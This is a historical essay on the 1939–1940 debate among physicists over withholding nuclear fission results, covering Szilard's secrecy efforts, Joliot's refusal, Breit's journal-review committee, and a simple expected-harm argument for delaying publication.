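# Secrecy in dual-use research: the 1939 nuclear publication debate, the Manhattan Project, and what they show for biology and AI

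## Nuclear fission and the discoveries that could be kept secret

In early 1939, physicists in New York and Paris were studying uranium fission, a newly discovered process that promised a powerful source of energy and, possibly, a bomb far stronger than any chemical explosive. They could publish their measurements, as scientists normally do, or, with Europe close to war, withhold them so that Nazi Germany could not use them. Spencer Weart pieced the episode together from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In the spring of 1939, one group tried to get physicists to agree not to publish, but failed. A year later, American physicists began to withhold their papers. The US government then built a far larger system of secrecy around the atomic bomb.

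Research on nuclear fission was dual-use, meaning that its results could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Three views of how to handle such research emerged between 1939 and 1945: that scientists should agree among themselves to withhold dangerous results, that they should publish them, and that the state should decide. The same disagreement has since returned over dangerous pathogens and artificial intelligence. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), treats the bomb as a loose reference case for new dual-use technologies. Ord compares it to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can hint at dangers but can't be used as a map.

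Five physicists recur in the story. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who left Germany in 1933, thought of the chain reaction that year and feared its military use from the start. Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York. He thought a chain reaction unlikely and disliked secrecy on principle. Frédéric Joliot led the competing team in Paris. He and Irène Joliot-Curie had won the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making new radioactive elements, as *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) recounts. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, brought the news of fission to the United States in January 1939. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, set up the system American physicists used from 1940 to screen one another's fission papers.

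### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin in December 1938, when they identified barium, a much lighter element, among the products of uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus without being pushed away. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a longtime collaborator who had fled Germany that year. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had broken in two. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) presented their explanation. A nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds it together while the electric repulsion between its protons pushes it apart, and the energy from an extra neutron can stretch the drop until it breaks in two.

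The two fragments bind their particles more tightly than the uranium nucleus did, and the difference comes out as energy. *Nuclear fission* (Mumpower, 2026) puts the gain at about 0.9 million electron volts for each of roughly 236 particles, or about 200 million electron volts per fission. The most energetic chemical reactions yield only a few electron volts. If every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, the energy released would equal that from burning about 2,700 tonnes of coal.

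A single fission releases too little energy to notice outside a laboratory. The discovery was alarming because fission might start a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split nucleus split further nuclei. Heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the fragments start out with too many and release some almost at once. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of 1945, compares the process to fire, in which a match gives off enough heat to light the fuel next to it, which then lights more fuel. None of the nuclear reactions that physicists had produced before 1939 could spread in this way.

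Whether a chain reaction can sustain itself depends on what happens to the neutrons. The report's chapter "Statement of the Problem" lists four possible outcomes. A neutron may escape from the uranium, a uranium nucleus may absorb it without splitting, an impurity may absorb it, or it may cause another fission. A larger lump of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through escape because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which the production of neutrons just balances all the losses.

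Absorption without fission is a harder problem, caused by the make-up of natural uranium. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7% is uranium-235, a slightly lighter isotope (form) of the same element. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 but not uranium-238, and uranium-238 readily absorbs neutrons of intermediate speed. One remedy is to separate the two isotopes, but they are chemically identical and differ little in mass, so this looked nearly hopeless. By 1940 nobody had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. Bohr reasoned in April 1939 that a bomb would take the whole effort of a country (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986).

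The other remedy is a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a reactor, a device for running a controlled chain reaction, can work on natural uranium. Fission neutrons emerge fast, and uranium-238 readily absorbs them at a middle range of speeds. In a moderator, they can slow past that range before they meet uranium again. A neutron loses the most speed when it hits something of about its own weight, so a moderator should consist of light atoms. It must also absorb hardly any neutrons. Ordinary hydrogen absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, does much better, but in 1940 only a Norwegian plant had produced it in quantity. American factories made graphite, a form of carbon, by the hundreds of tons a year. Much therefore depended on a dull-looking measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs.

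A reactor also produces plutonium, which the physicists of early 1939 had not foreseen. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Slow neutrons split plutonium-239 as they split uranium-235, but because plutonium is a different element from uranium, the two can be separated chemically. Uranium-238, which had seemed useless, could therefore be made into a second nuclear explosive.

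### Why one number mattered

The 1939 dispute centred on *v*, the average number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. If a share *p* of those neutrons cause another fission, each fission leads to *v* × *p* further fissions. The reaction dies out if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the threshold is *p* = 1/*v*.

The table applies this to the Columbia estimate, the midpoint of the Paris estimate, and the true value of about 2.5. For illustration, the last column assumes an arrangement of uranium in which 45% of neutrons cause another fission.

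| Source of the value | Neutrons per fission | Share that must cause another fission | Fissions per fission if the share is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, March 1939 | 2 | 50% | 0.90 |
| True value | about 2.5 | 40% | 1.13 |
| Paris, April 1939 | 3.5 | 29% | 1.58 |

With the same uranium and the same losses, a chain reaction would die out under the Columbia figure but grow under the other two. After 80 generations, ten thousand fissions would dwindle to about two at 0.90, while a single fission would lead to about twelve thousand at 1.13.

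People were frightened by the extreme case, in which each fission causes two more. At the true number of neutrons per fission, this requires 80% of the neutrons to cause another fission. Successive generations then contain 1, 2, 4, 8 fissions and so on, and 80 generations contain 2<sup>80</sup> − 1 in all, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. This is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235. Half of these fissions happen in the last generation and 99.9% in the last ten. Ord writes that the energy of one fission must be scaled up by more than 20 orders of magnitude to be of any use, and that exponential growth can do this.

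Measuring *v* was difficult because the experimenter had to detect a few new neutrons among the many used to start the fissions. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons with Uranium*, therefore used slow neutrons as the trigger and a detector that responded to fast ones. They put 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide beside a radium and beryllium source and counted about 50 pulses a minute. When they shielded the uranium with cadmium, which stops slow neutrons, the count fell to 5. They attributed the difference of 45 to neutrons from fission. To learn how many fissions had produced them, they swapped in a chamber lined with uranium oxide. It registered 45 fissions a minute from a surface layer of an estimated 0.13 grams, which implied about 800,000 a minute in the full sample. After allowing for the detector's size and sensitivity,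 they calculated "about two" neutrons per fission, which they called only a rough estimate.

The Paris team reported 3.5 neutrons per fission, with an uncertainty of 0.7 either way. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) also lists other early values: 2.2 from Herbert Anderson and Fermi, 2.3 from a measurement by Zinn and Szilard, and 3.05 from Louis Turner of Princeton. The estimates were still changing after the bomb project had begun, and in the autumn of 1943 Fermi lowered his own from 2.2 to 2.0. The Smyth Report gives only a range of one to three for what physicists generally knew in June 1940. A chain reaction is impossible at one neutron per fission, because every neutron would have to cause another fission, but at three only a third of them would have to.

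The number at issue in 1939 was neither obvious nor well measured. The Paris figure was less accurate than its rival, but it was the one that made a chain reaction look easy. Weart credits its publication with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

### What physicists published and what they withheld

The neutron count was one of several discoveries that together showed how to build an atomic bomb. Weart lists some of them, grouped by whether they were published at the time.

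| Date | Discovery | Discoverers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Bombarding elements with alpha particles (helium nuclei) or neutrons can make them radioactive | Joliot and Joliot-Curie (France); Fermi (Italy) | Published |
| December 1938 | Neutrons can split uranium | Hahn and Strassmann (Germany); Frisch (Denmark); Meitner (Sweden) | Published |
| March 1939 | Fission releases neutrons | Anderson, Fermi and Hanstein (US); Szilard and Zinn (US); Halban, Joliot and Kowarski (France) | Published |
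| March 1939 | Each fission releases two or three neutrons | The same groups | Published |
| March 1939 | Uranium-235 is the form that undergoes fission | Bohr and Wheeler (US) | Published |
| June 1939 to February 1940 | A reactor can sustain itself, given a suitable moderator | Szilard (US); Halban, Joliot, Kowarski and Perrin (France); Heisenberg (Germany); several groups (USSR) | Withheld |
| Spring 1940 | Carbon is a suitable moderator | Anderson and Fermi (US) | Withheld |
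| Spring 1940 | Reactors can produce plutonium, which undergoes fission | Turner (US) | Withheld |
| Spring 1940 | It is possible to isolate enough uranium-235 for an explosive critical mass | Frisch and Peierls (UK) | Withheld |

The dates are approximate. Badash and colleagues date Bohr's theoretical argument about uranium-235 to February 1939, and an experiment confirmed it a year later. The Paris estimate of neutrons per fission appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 1939.

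All the other discoveries depended on fission, which Hahn published almost immediately, before anyone had proposed secrecy. The next step, seeing that a neutron chain reaction might be possible, followed so readily that secrecy had little chance of containing it. By Ord's account, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of such a reaction in the six years before 1939. After the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. Nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by December 1939.

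Ord diagrams the requirements for a bomb, showing which steps were necessary on every route and which were alternatives. A country needed fission, the chain reaction and a large political commitment. It could then use either uranium-235 or plutonium, and it could build a plutonium reactor with either graphite or heavy water. Withholding Turner's paper on plutonium therefore hid only one of the two routes. A country also needed factories, which no paper could supply, and separating uranium-235 took about 60% of the American project's budget.

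Some of the withheld results were also easier to keep secret than others. Physicists in four countries found independently that a reactor should work, so each country was withholding something the others already had. *An Early History of Heavy Water* records that the Paris team lodged a sealed envelope with the French Academy of Sciences at the end of October 1939. Szilard sent his calculations to an American journal in February 1940 and asked it not to print them. The carbon result was easier to keep secret. Anyone who understood reactors could see that carbon was worth trying, but finding out whether it would work required a delicate measurement, and German physicists who later made their own reached the opposite conclusion.

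## The attempt to stop publication, 1933 to 1940

### The secret patent and the 1935 proposal

Szilard first proposed secrecy for nuclear research in 1935, three years before Hahn and Strassmann found fission. The proposal rested on his earlier idea of a chain reaction. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". Badash and colleagues attribute the remark to his irritation with wild speculation. Szilard, who had recently arrived in London, recalled long afterwards that the chain reaction occurred to him on a walk that autumn, while he was thinking about Rutherford's remark. His recollection is the only source for the walk, but he had written the idea into a patent application by the middle of 1934.

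Weart explains that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict the use of his work. Szilard asked the British government to keep his patent secret, warning of a small but real chance of building explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The government agreed, and the patent stayed unpublished until 1949. A weapon designer would have learned very little from it, because Szilard did not know which element would work. In his main example, beryllium and carbon passed neutrons back and forth, including a heavier kind of neutron that nobody had shown to exist.

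In 1935 Szilard turned from the patent to persuading his colleagues. He told one professor that his ideas might cause an industrial revolution but could cause a disaster first, and that physicists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. In a letter to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, he proposed that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected little support, because to many people it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists were indeed unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about every version he had described so far. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

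By the end of 1938 Szilard himself had given up on the chain reaction. His last candidate was indium, a metal that behaved oddly under neutron bombardment, but his experiments showed that this behavior had an ordinary explanation. Szilard's "Reminiscences," as edited in *The Intellectual Migration*, reports that he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent on 21 December 1938, the month fission was discovered. On 26 January 1939 he cabled to cancel the withdrawal, and he confirmed this by letter on 2 February, the same day he wrote to Joliot.

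### Letters to Paris

Szilard had heard about fission in January from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian at Princeton. He wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot at once because he thought they were the most likely to look for neutrons from fission, but a fever kept him in bed for a week or more. Meanwhile, Fermi talked about a possible chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington. When Szilard recovered, he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the subject ought to stay secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!", and from that day the two men disagreed about what caution required. The evidence for this famous exchange is Szilard's own account, which he tape-recorded many years later.

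Szilard also recalled a telegram from late January that Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's team, had sent to George Placzek, a physicist who had just come from Paris. A secretary at Columbia opened it by mistake. It read "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard concluded that Joliot was working on fission and holding back his results until he was ready to publish. Weart points out that Joliot did not begin his fission experiments until late January, after Placzek had left, so nobody knows what the telegram was about. Szilard was still right about what Joliot was now doing, and he decided to write to him.

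Szilard and Joliot were already in contact. In November 1937 Joliot had offered Szilard the use of a high-voltage tube that his laboratory was rebuilding (Joliot 1937). On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot so that he would understand a cable Szilard might have to send in some weeks. He wrote that a few physicists in New York had asked whether fission released neutrons. If it released more than one, a chain reaction would be possible, and this might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". The physicists had discussed whether to keep such results out of the journals and ask colleagues in Britain and France to do the same, but had reached no conclusion. Szilard promised to cable if they did. He hoped that there would be too few neutrons to worry about, and added that his American colleagues would take Joliot's opinion seriously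 if he came to favour secrecy.

In this letter, Szilard asked Joliot only for news, but he later remembered making a firmer request. In a note filed with their correspondence, he wrote that he had suggested they work together to keep any positive results secret. In his reminiscences, he said he had told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Szilard had told the French to expect a cable, but none came for eight weeks.

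Fermi's own letter to Joliot, dated 4 February, made Szilard's look even more like a private venture. Fermi wrote that he was trying to understand uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but he did not mention secrecy. In *Spencer Weart's Interview* (Kelly, 2018), Weart described the nuclear physicists of the time as friendly rivals who exchanged ideas freely and then hurried home to publish first. Joliot and Irène Joliot-Curie had already come close to discovering both the neutron and the positron, but others explained what the couple had seen. The French could reasonably infer from Fermi's letter that Columbia would publish as soon as it had a result.

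Both sides now searched for the neutrons. Szilard had no post and no money for equipment, so he borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Columbia allowed him to work there for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group, which had been struggling with a less suitable neutron source, borrowed Szilard's and found them too.

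The Columbia physicists finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what the Munich agreement had left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on the 16th. Szilard recalled that they asked the journal to hold the papers briefly while they decided what to do. Three days later he met Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, in Washington. Szilard and Teller wanted to keep the papers secret, and Fermi wanted to publish. After a long discussion, Fermi said that this was a democracy and that he would abide by the majority. He agreed to have the journal delay the papers indefinitely. This account of the meeting is also Szilard's.

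The agreement ended almost immediately. Before Szilard could send his cable, he learned that Halban, Joliot and Lew Kowarski had reported in the 18 March issue of *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Kowarski testified in 1967 that the team had waited for the promised cable and, when it didn't arrive, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that if the Columbia group stayed silent, they could read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs, and he would then have to agree to secrecy. Fermi was unconvinced, but agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, who headed the physics department.

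### The telegram of 31 March

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to build the agreement he would need to see. They approached Paris through Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist who had been close to Halban for years. Weisskopf later said they knew the attempt was hopeless but thought they had to make it. He and Szilard drafted a telegram, and on 31 March Weisskopf sent it to Halban from Princeton under his own name.

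The telegram informed Joliot that several physicists had sent papers on the subject to *Physical Review* before his own note appeared, and that they had agreed to delay them for the reasons in Szilard's letter. It asked whether he would do the same. Under the proposal, authors would still send papers to journals, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, authors would send their manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Most of this came from Szilard's plan of 1935, but the use of journals was new. Their records of when papers arrived would prove who had made a discovery first. Weisskopf and Szilard did not say who would decide when the danger had passed.

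On the same day, Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist in Manchester, about a remote but real chance of "grave misuse in Europe". He asked whether *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* would take part. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge to ask him to support Blackett, and stressed the urgency. He explained that the Americans were willing to hold back their papers but knew they might lose by it if physicists elsewhere kept publishing. Blackett and another prominent physicist, John Cockcroft, promptly promised their support and expected both journals to cooperate.

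Bohr, who was still in the United States, was harder to persuade. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought it difficult or impossible to keep important results from military experts. He went along with the plan anyway. He drafted a letter asking his colleagues at his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on fission until they had cabled him their results and received an answer, but he apparently did not send it right away.

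The group also had to win over other American laboratories. Merle Tuve's team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington had seen neutrons come out of uranium and promised to withhold future papers. Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois joined as well. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, probably heard about the plan when he visited New York on 3 April. The most useful recruit was John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*. He saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put any newcomer to the subject in touch with the group. By early April the physicists had support in the United States and Britain, and Bohr's qualified consent, but the French had not agreed.

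### Joliot's refusal and Pegram's decision

The French team of Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled their first answer around 5 April. They said they had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised. They called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because they had learned the week before that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts.

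This objection rested partly on a mistake. Roberts, a member of Tuve's team, had seen neutrons that came from the radioactive fragments some seconds after fission. These are too few to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. The neutrons that mattered come out during fission itself, and the French had been the first to report those in print. But when Science Service summarised the French paper on 16 March, it described the result as confirming what the Carnegie team had already announced. Weart thinks it very likely that the French saw this second release. They would have concluded from it that the important facts were already leaking out in America and that somebody else was getting the credit.

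Szilard answered at once on Weisskopf's behalf. He explained that Roberts's papers concerned delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that Tuve's team had promised to cooperate. The Americans had so far held back their own papers, and he asked whether the French would do the same or thought that everything should be published. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and that his opinion was "to publish now".

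Joliot gave his reasons more fully in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that the question had embarrassed him, since he had been among the first to understand Szilard's concern. He added that other people were working on fission too, and that newspapers and scientific journals had already explained clearly how much energy it might release. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject. His colleagues later recalled further motives, including competition and the need for research money. The Smyth Report gives a narrower explanation, that Joliot refused "apparently" because *Physical Review* had printed one letter submitted before all the Americans had joined. That fits the first cable fairly well, although the French complained there about a press release, not a journal.

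Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. Later summaries, such as one by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, attribute the plan's collapse to Joliot's refusal. Weart agrees that the refusal and the earlier French note doomed the plan, but he adds that Pegram did not know how much support Szilard's friends had gathered elsewhere. Szilard remembered another cause. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments, and concluded that the secret had already spread that far. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber himself and pledged him to secrecy. If Szilard's memory is right, Pegram concluded that the agreement had failed when it was working. Szilard said he heard this from Pegram, but no letter confirms it.

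Szilard cabled Joliot that the Columbia papers would now appear, and *Physical Review* printed them in its 15 April issue, after the physicists had held them back for about a month. On 7 April the French had sent their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission to *Nature*, which published it on 22 April. The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

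The most alarming estimate was in print in *Nature*, but Szilard, who had tried hardest to prevent its publication, still privately believed the number was lower. In his *Memorandum* (1939), dated 23 April, he wrote that it was "almost certain" that each fission released about two neutrons, and that experiments under way would soon confirm this. He expected that simple tests could then settle whether fast neutrons would sustain a chain reaction.

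### A second line of defence

Szilard did not answer Joliot's letter until 5 July. He regretted that physicists had failed to agree on a common policy, but said that "the really dangerous questions" had not yet come up. If they did, he wrote, it might be possible to stop certain types of publication and so set up "a sort of second line of defense".

Szilard had failed to arrange secrecy with others, but he was already practising it himself. In early July he had worked out that a reactor made of uranium and graphite looked very promising, and between 3 and 11 July he sent Fermi four letters about it, urging him to move quickly towards a full-scale test. One of these has the same date as his letter to Joliot, in which he did not mention graphite.

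The secrecy was selective. Over the spring Szilard, Fermi and Fermi's student Herbert Anderson tested whether uranium in water could sustain a chain reaction. They thought it could until Placzek showed them that water absorbed too many neutrons. They published this work in *Physical Review* on 1 August. When war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but papers continued to appear in the neutral United States almost as before.

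Szilard now hoped the US government would step in. Einstein had signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by Szilard and dated 2 August 1939, and in October Roosevelt set up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard urged Briggs to take up the question of secrecy. He also suggested paying physicists who withheld their work. He argued that a young scientist without a reputation gave up a good deal by not publishing and should receive a supplement to his university salary, perhaps from a special fund. The committee acted on neither proposal.

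### The papers withheld in 1940

Early in 1940 Szilard read a paper by Joliot's team, printed in the October 1939 issue of a French journal, on a chain reaction in uranium and water. Fermi told him he did not think much of it. But Szilard saw from the French experiment, which was arranged differently from the one at Columbia, that uranium and water came very close to sustaining a reaction. He reasoned that a reaction should succeed with graphite in place of water. He had told Fermi in March 1939 that the side that kept silent could still read the other side's results, as he had now done with the French paper.

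Szilard wrote up his calculations as "Divergent Chain Reactions in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon". He sent *Physical Review* a short version on 6 February and the full paper on 14 February, each time asking Tate to delay publication. That day the journal's publisher, the American Institute of Physics (1940), confirmed that it would keep the manuscript in its office until he released it.

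Weart presents this as the one act of censorship entirely within Szilard's power. *The Intellectual Migration* shows that Szilard was also using the threat of publication to get the government's attention. He had heard nothing from the government for months, and he told Einstein that he would publish unless officials asked him not to and were willing to act. On 7 March Einstein wrote to Alexander Sachs, the economist who had carried his first letter to Roosevelt, that the papers would appear unless someone held them up. Sachs forwarded the letter to the White House. Einstein's letter, written at the time, supports Szilard's memory on this point.

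Roosevelt replied that the Uranium Committee should meet again. According to Szilard, Briggs at first meant to exclude him and Fermi because the matter was secret, although the secret information came largely from them. Both attended in the end. At the meeting on 27 April, Szilard again asked for a policy on publication. Only Admiral Harold Bowen, the director of the Naval Research Laboratory, who was there as an observer, responded. He suggested that the scientists working on uranium jointly impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves.

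Szilard had begun to do this one paper at a time. In late April he persuaded Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi were also measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs, using graphite bought with the committee's first $6,000. They found that it absorbs very few, so graphite could serve as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Soon afterwards Pegram, who had decided in favor of publication a year earlier, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied. The quarrel is known only from Szilard's account, but the Smyth Report shows that the result existed by 15 May, when Sachs reported it in a letter to Roosevelt's aide, General Edwin Watson.

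Szilard considered raising the question with France again. In two drafts to Joliot from April 1940, he wrote that, according to reports, Germany had stopped publishing on uranium and was working on it in secret. He was now inclined to delay publication himself, though he had not discussed this with anyone else, and he asked whether Joliot had changed his policy. Joliot's team had already deposited its reactor work in a sealed envelope in October 1939. Germany invaded France a month after Szilard wrote the drafts.

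By then other physicists knew to ask Szilard whether their work was safe to publish. On 27 May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a short paper, "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner thought it was probably too speculative to do any harm, but preferred to let somebody else judge. The paper predicted the sequence by which a reactor makes plutonium, which neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of. Szilard wrote back immediately that his own paper was secret, in terms that implied an official effort to withhold such work, though none existed. Turner asked *Physical Review* to delay his paper, and Szilard asked Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, to help set up a committee that could organise the effort he had implied.

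Asking authors one by one could not reach people who did not know their results were sensitive. On 15 June *Physical Review* published "Radioactive Element 93" by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first step in the sequence Turner had predicted. They were interested in elements heavier than uranium and had not connected their work with fission. Lawrence, their laboratory's director, had probably known of the 1939 plan for more than a year, and Tate, the journal's editor, certainly had. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. A careful reader could now take the same next step as Turner, whose own paper the journal was holding unpublished.

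### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit had already begun a more systematic effort to control what American journals published about fission. Long conversations with Szilard and Wigner had convinced him of the danger, and he had recently joined the physical sciences division of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. At a division meeting, he proposed a committee to do this. The Smyth Report dates the proposal to April 1940, whereas Weart puts Breit's first steps around the beginning of June. Both can be right if Breit made the proposal in April and started writing to editors in June, when the Academy gave the committee formal status.

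The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest. Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, chaired it, and Breit ran the subcommittee on uranium. The subcommittee's other members were Briggs, Pegram, Urey, Wigner and the physicist Jesse Beams. In a telephone interview, *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit said that some colleagues had been sceptical and that one of them, Lee DuBridge, later admitted to having been wrong. Breit had described his subject as isotopes to avoid the word uranium. He left out Szilard, who had argued for such a body since 1935, because of a certain prejudice against him. Breit misremembered at least one detail, naming Frank Jewett, the Academy's president, as chairman of the parent committee.

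The system depended on the journals. An editor who doubted whether to print a paper on fission sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit sent it to the other members for comment and then told the editor what they had decided. They cleared the papers they judged innocuous and allowed only a limited number of workers in the field to see copies of the rest. This settled who would judge whether a paper was dangerous, which the Weisskopf telegram had left open. Authors also no longer had to recognise the danger themselves, as McMillan and Abelson had failed to do.

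None of this had legal force. Members had no official security clearance, and the government took no part in the decisions. Breit could only promise authors that their papers would eventually appear, perhaps as a book, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The plan met some disapproval, but editors and leading physicists accepted it within weeks. As the German army pursued what was left of the French army, Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

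Weart describes the resulting censorship of American fission research as total. The Smyth Report calls it very successful and congratulates the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation". Neither gives a count of the papers that Breit's group reviewed, passed or withheld, so they don't show how strict the reviewers were or how often they disagreed. The only firm number is for the parent committee, which within a year had secured the cooperation of 237 journals in every field related to defence, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. Letters between Breit and Tate about the restrictions survive in the American Physical Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947*, along with correspondence from Fermi, Szilard, Urey and Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium.

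The reviewers had less and less to do once the government began hiring physicists for military research, because few people were left to submit papers on fission. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new research that was not secret. Breit's arrangement still formally existed in June 1945.

The scientists who had relied on his promise had to wait until after the war, and by then physicists were no longer the only ones deciding what could be published. In the spring of 1946 the army was preparing to relax its secrecy rules, and Tate was corresponding with Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised the army on what to release. APS News (2024) suggests that Tate may have held up an issue of *Physical Review* until he had Tolman's answer. The journal then printed papers on plutonium that had been held back since the war.

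## The argument for withholding dangerous results

Szilard's argument for secrecy did not depend on a bomb being likely, because it concerned what physicists should do while they were still unsure. When he wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939, nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. He called his letter "merely a precaution" and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

### Two kinds of caution

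After Fermi answered "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy, Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission would release neutrons and so allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited.

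Szilard thought that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and preparing for it. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's recollection that the two rarely disagreed on scientific matters, but disagreed from the start about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war".

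Scientists are usually cautious in the way Fermi was, because a researcher who claims too much misleads everyone else. But this kind of caution is a poor guide to when to take precautions. A 10% chance of a chain reaction may be too low for a physicist to announce one in print, but it is far more than enough to justify precautions against one. Ord adds that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest, because they wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. Szilard also stood to lose by waiting, since he had his own discovery to publish and no university post.

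Rabi's remark about pneumonia is the shortest version of the argument for withholding, but by the spring he was urging Szilard to give way. He did so because nobody else in the Columbia group wanted to withhold the papers, and Szilard's position there would become impossible if he held out.

### Weighing the two errors

Physicists who did not know whether a result was dangerous had reason to wait. If they withheld a paper that proved harmless, they could publish it later, having lost some time and perhaps some credit, but they could not take back a dangerous paper once people in Berlin had read it. Waiting was especially attractive in early 1939 because experiments already under way would soon show whether fission released the neutrons needed for a chain reaction.

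Neither Szilard nor Fermi wrote down a formula, but the argument implies one. Physicists should withhold a result when

*p* × *H* > *V*

where *p* is the probability that publication leads to misuse, *H* is the harm the misuse would do, and *V* is the value of publishing now instead of later. *V* is usually much smaller than the full value of the discovery, because the physicists can still publish it after the delay.

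The numbers in this example are invented, except for Fermi's 10%. Suppose that *V* is 1 unit for a year's delay and that a German atomic bomb would do 5,000 units of harm. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a chain reaction is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that Germany would use the published result to build a bomb during the war. The probability of misuse is then 0.1%, and the expected harm is 5 units, which is five times *V*. In this example, physicists should withhold the paper even though they are 90% sure that a chain reaction is impossible.

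Fermi could have accepted this reasoning and still published. If the chance of a wartime bomb were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected harm would fall to half a unit, less than the harm from waiting. Weart explains that Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They had not seriously considered separating enough uranium-235, and nobody had yet thought of plutonium. Their estimate was low partly because they considered only the route they knew. Szilard did not know the other routes either, but by assuming the danger was real, he guarded against routes he hadn't thought of.

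### When a rival will soon find the result

So far the example assumes that Germany could get the result only by reading it. Withholding prevents nothing if German physicists find it themselves in time to use it. If *r* is the probability that they do, the condition for withholding becomes

*p* × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *V*

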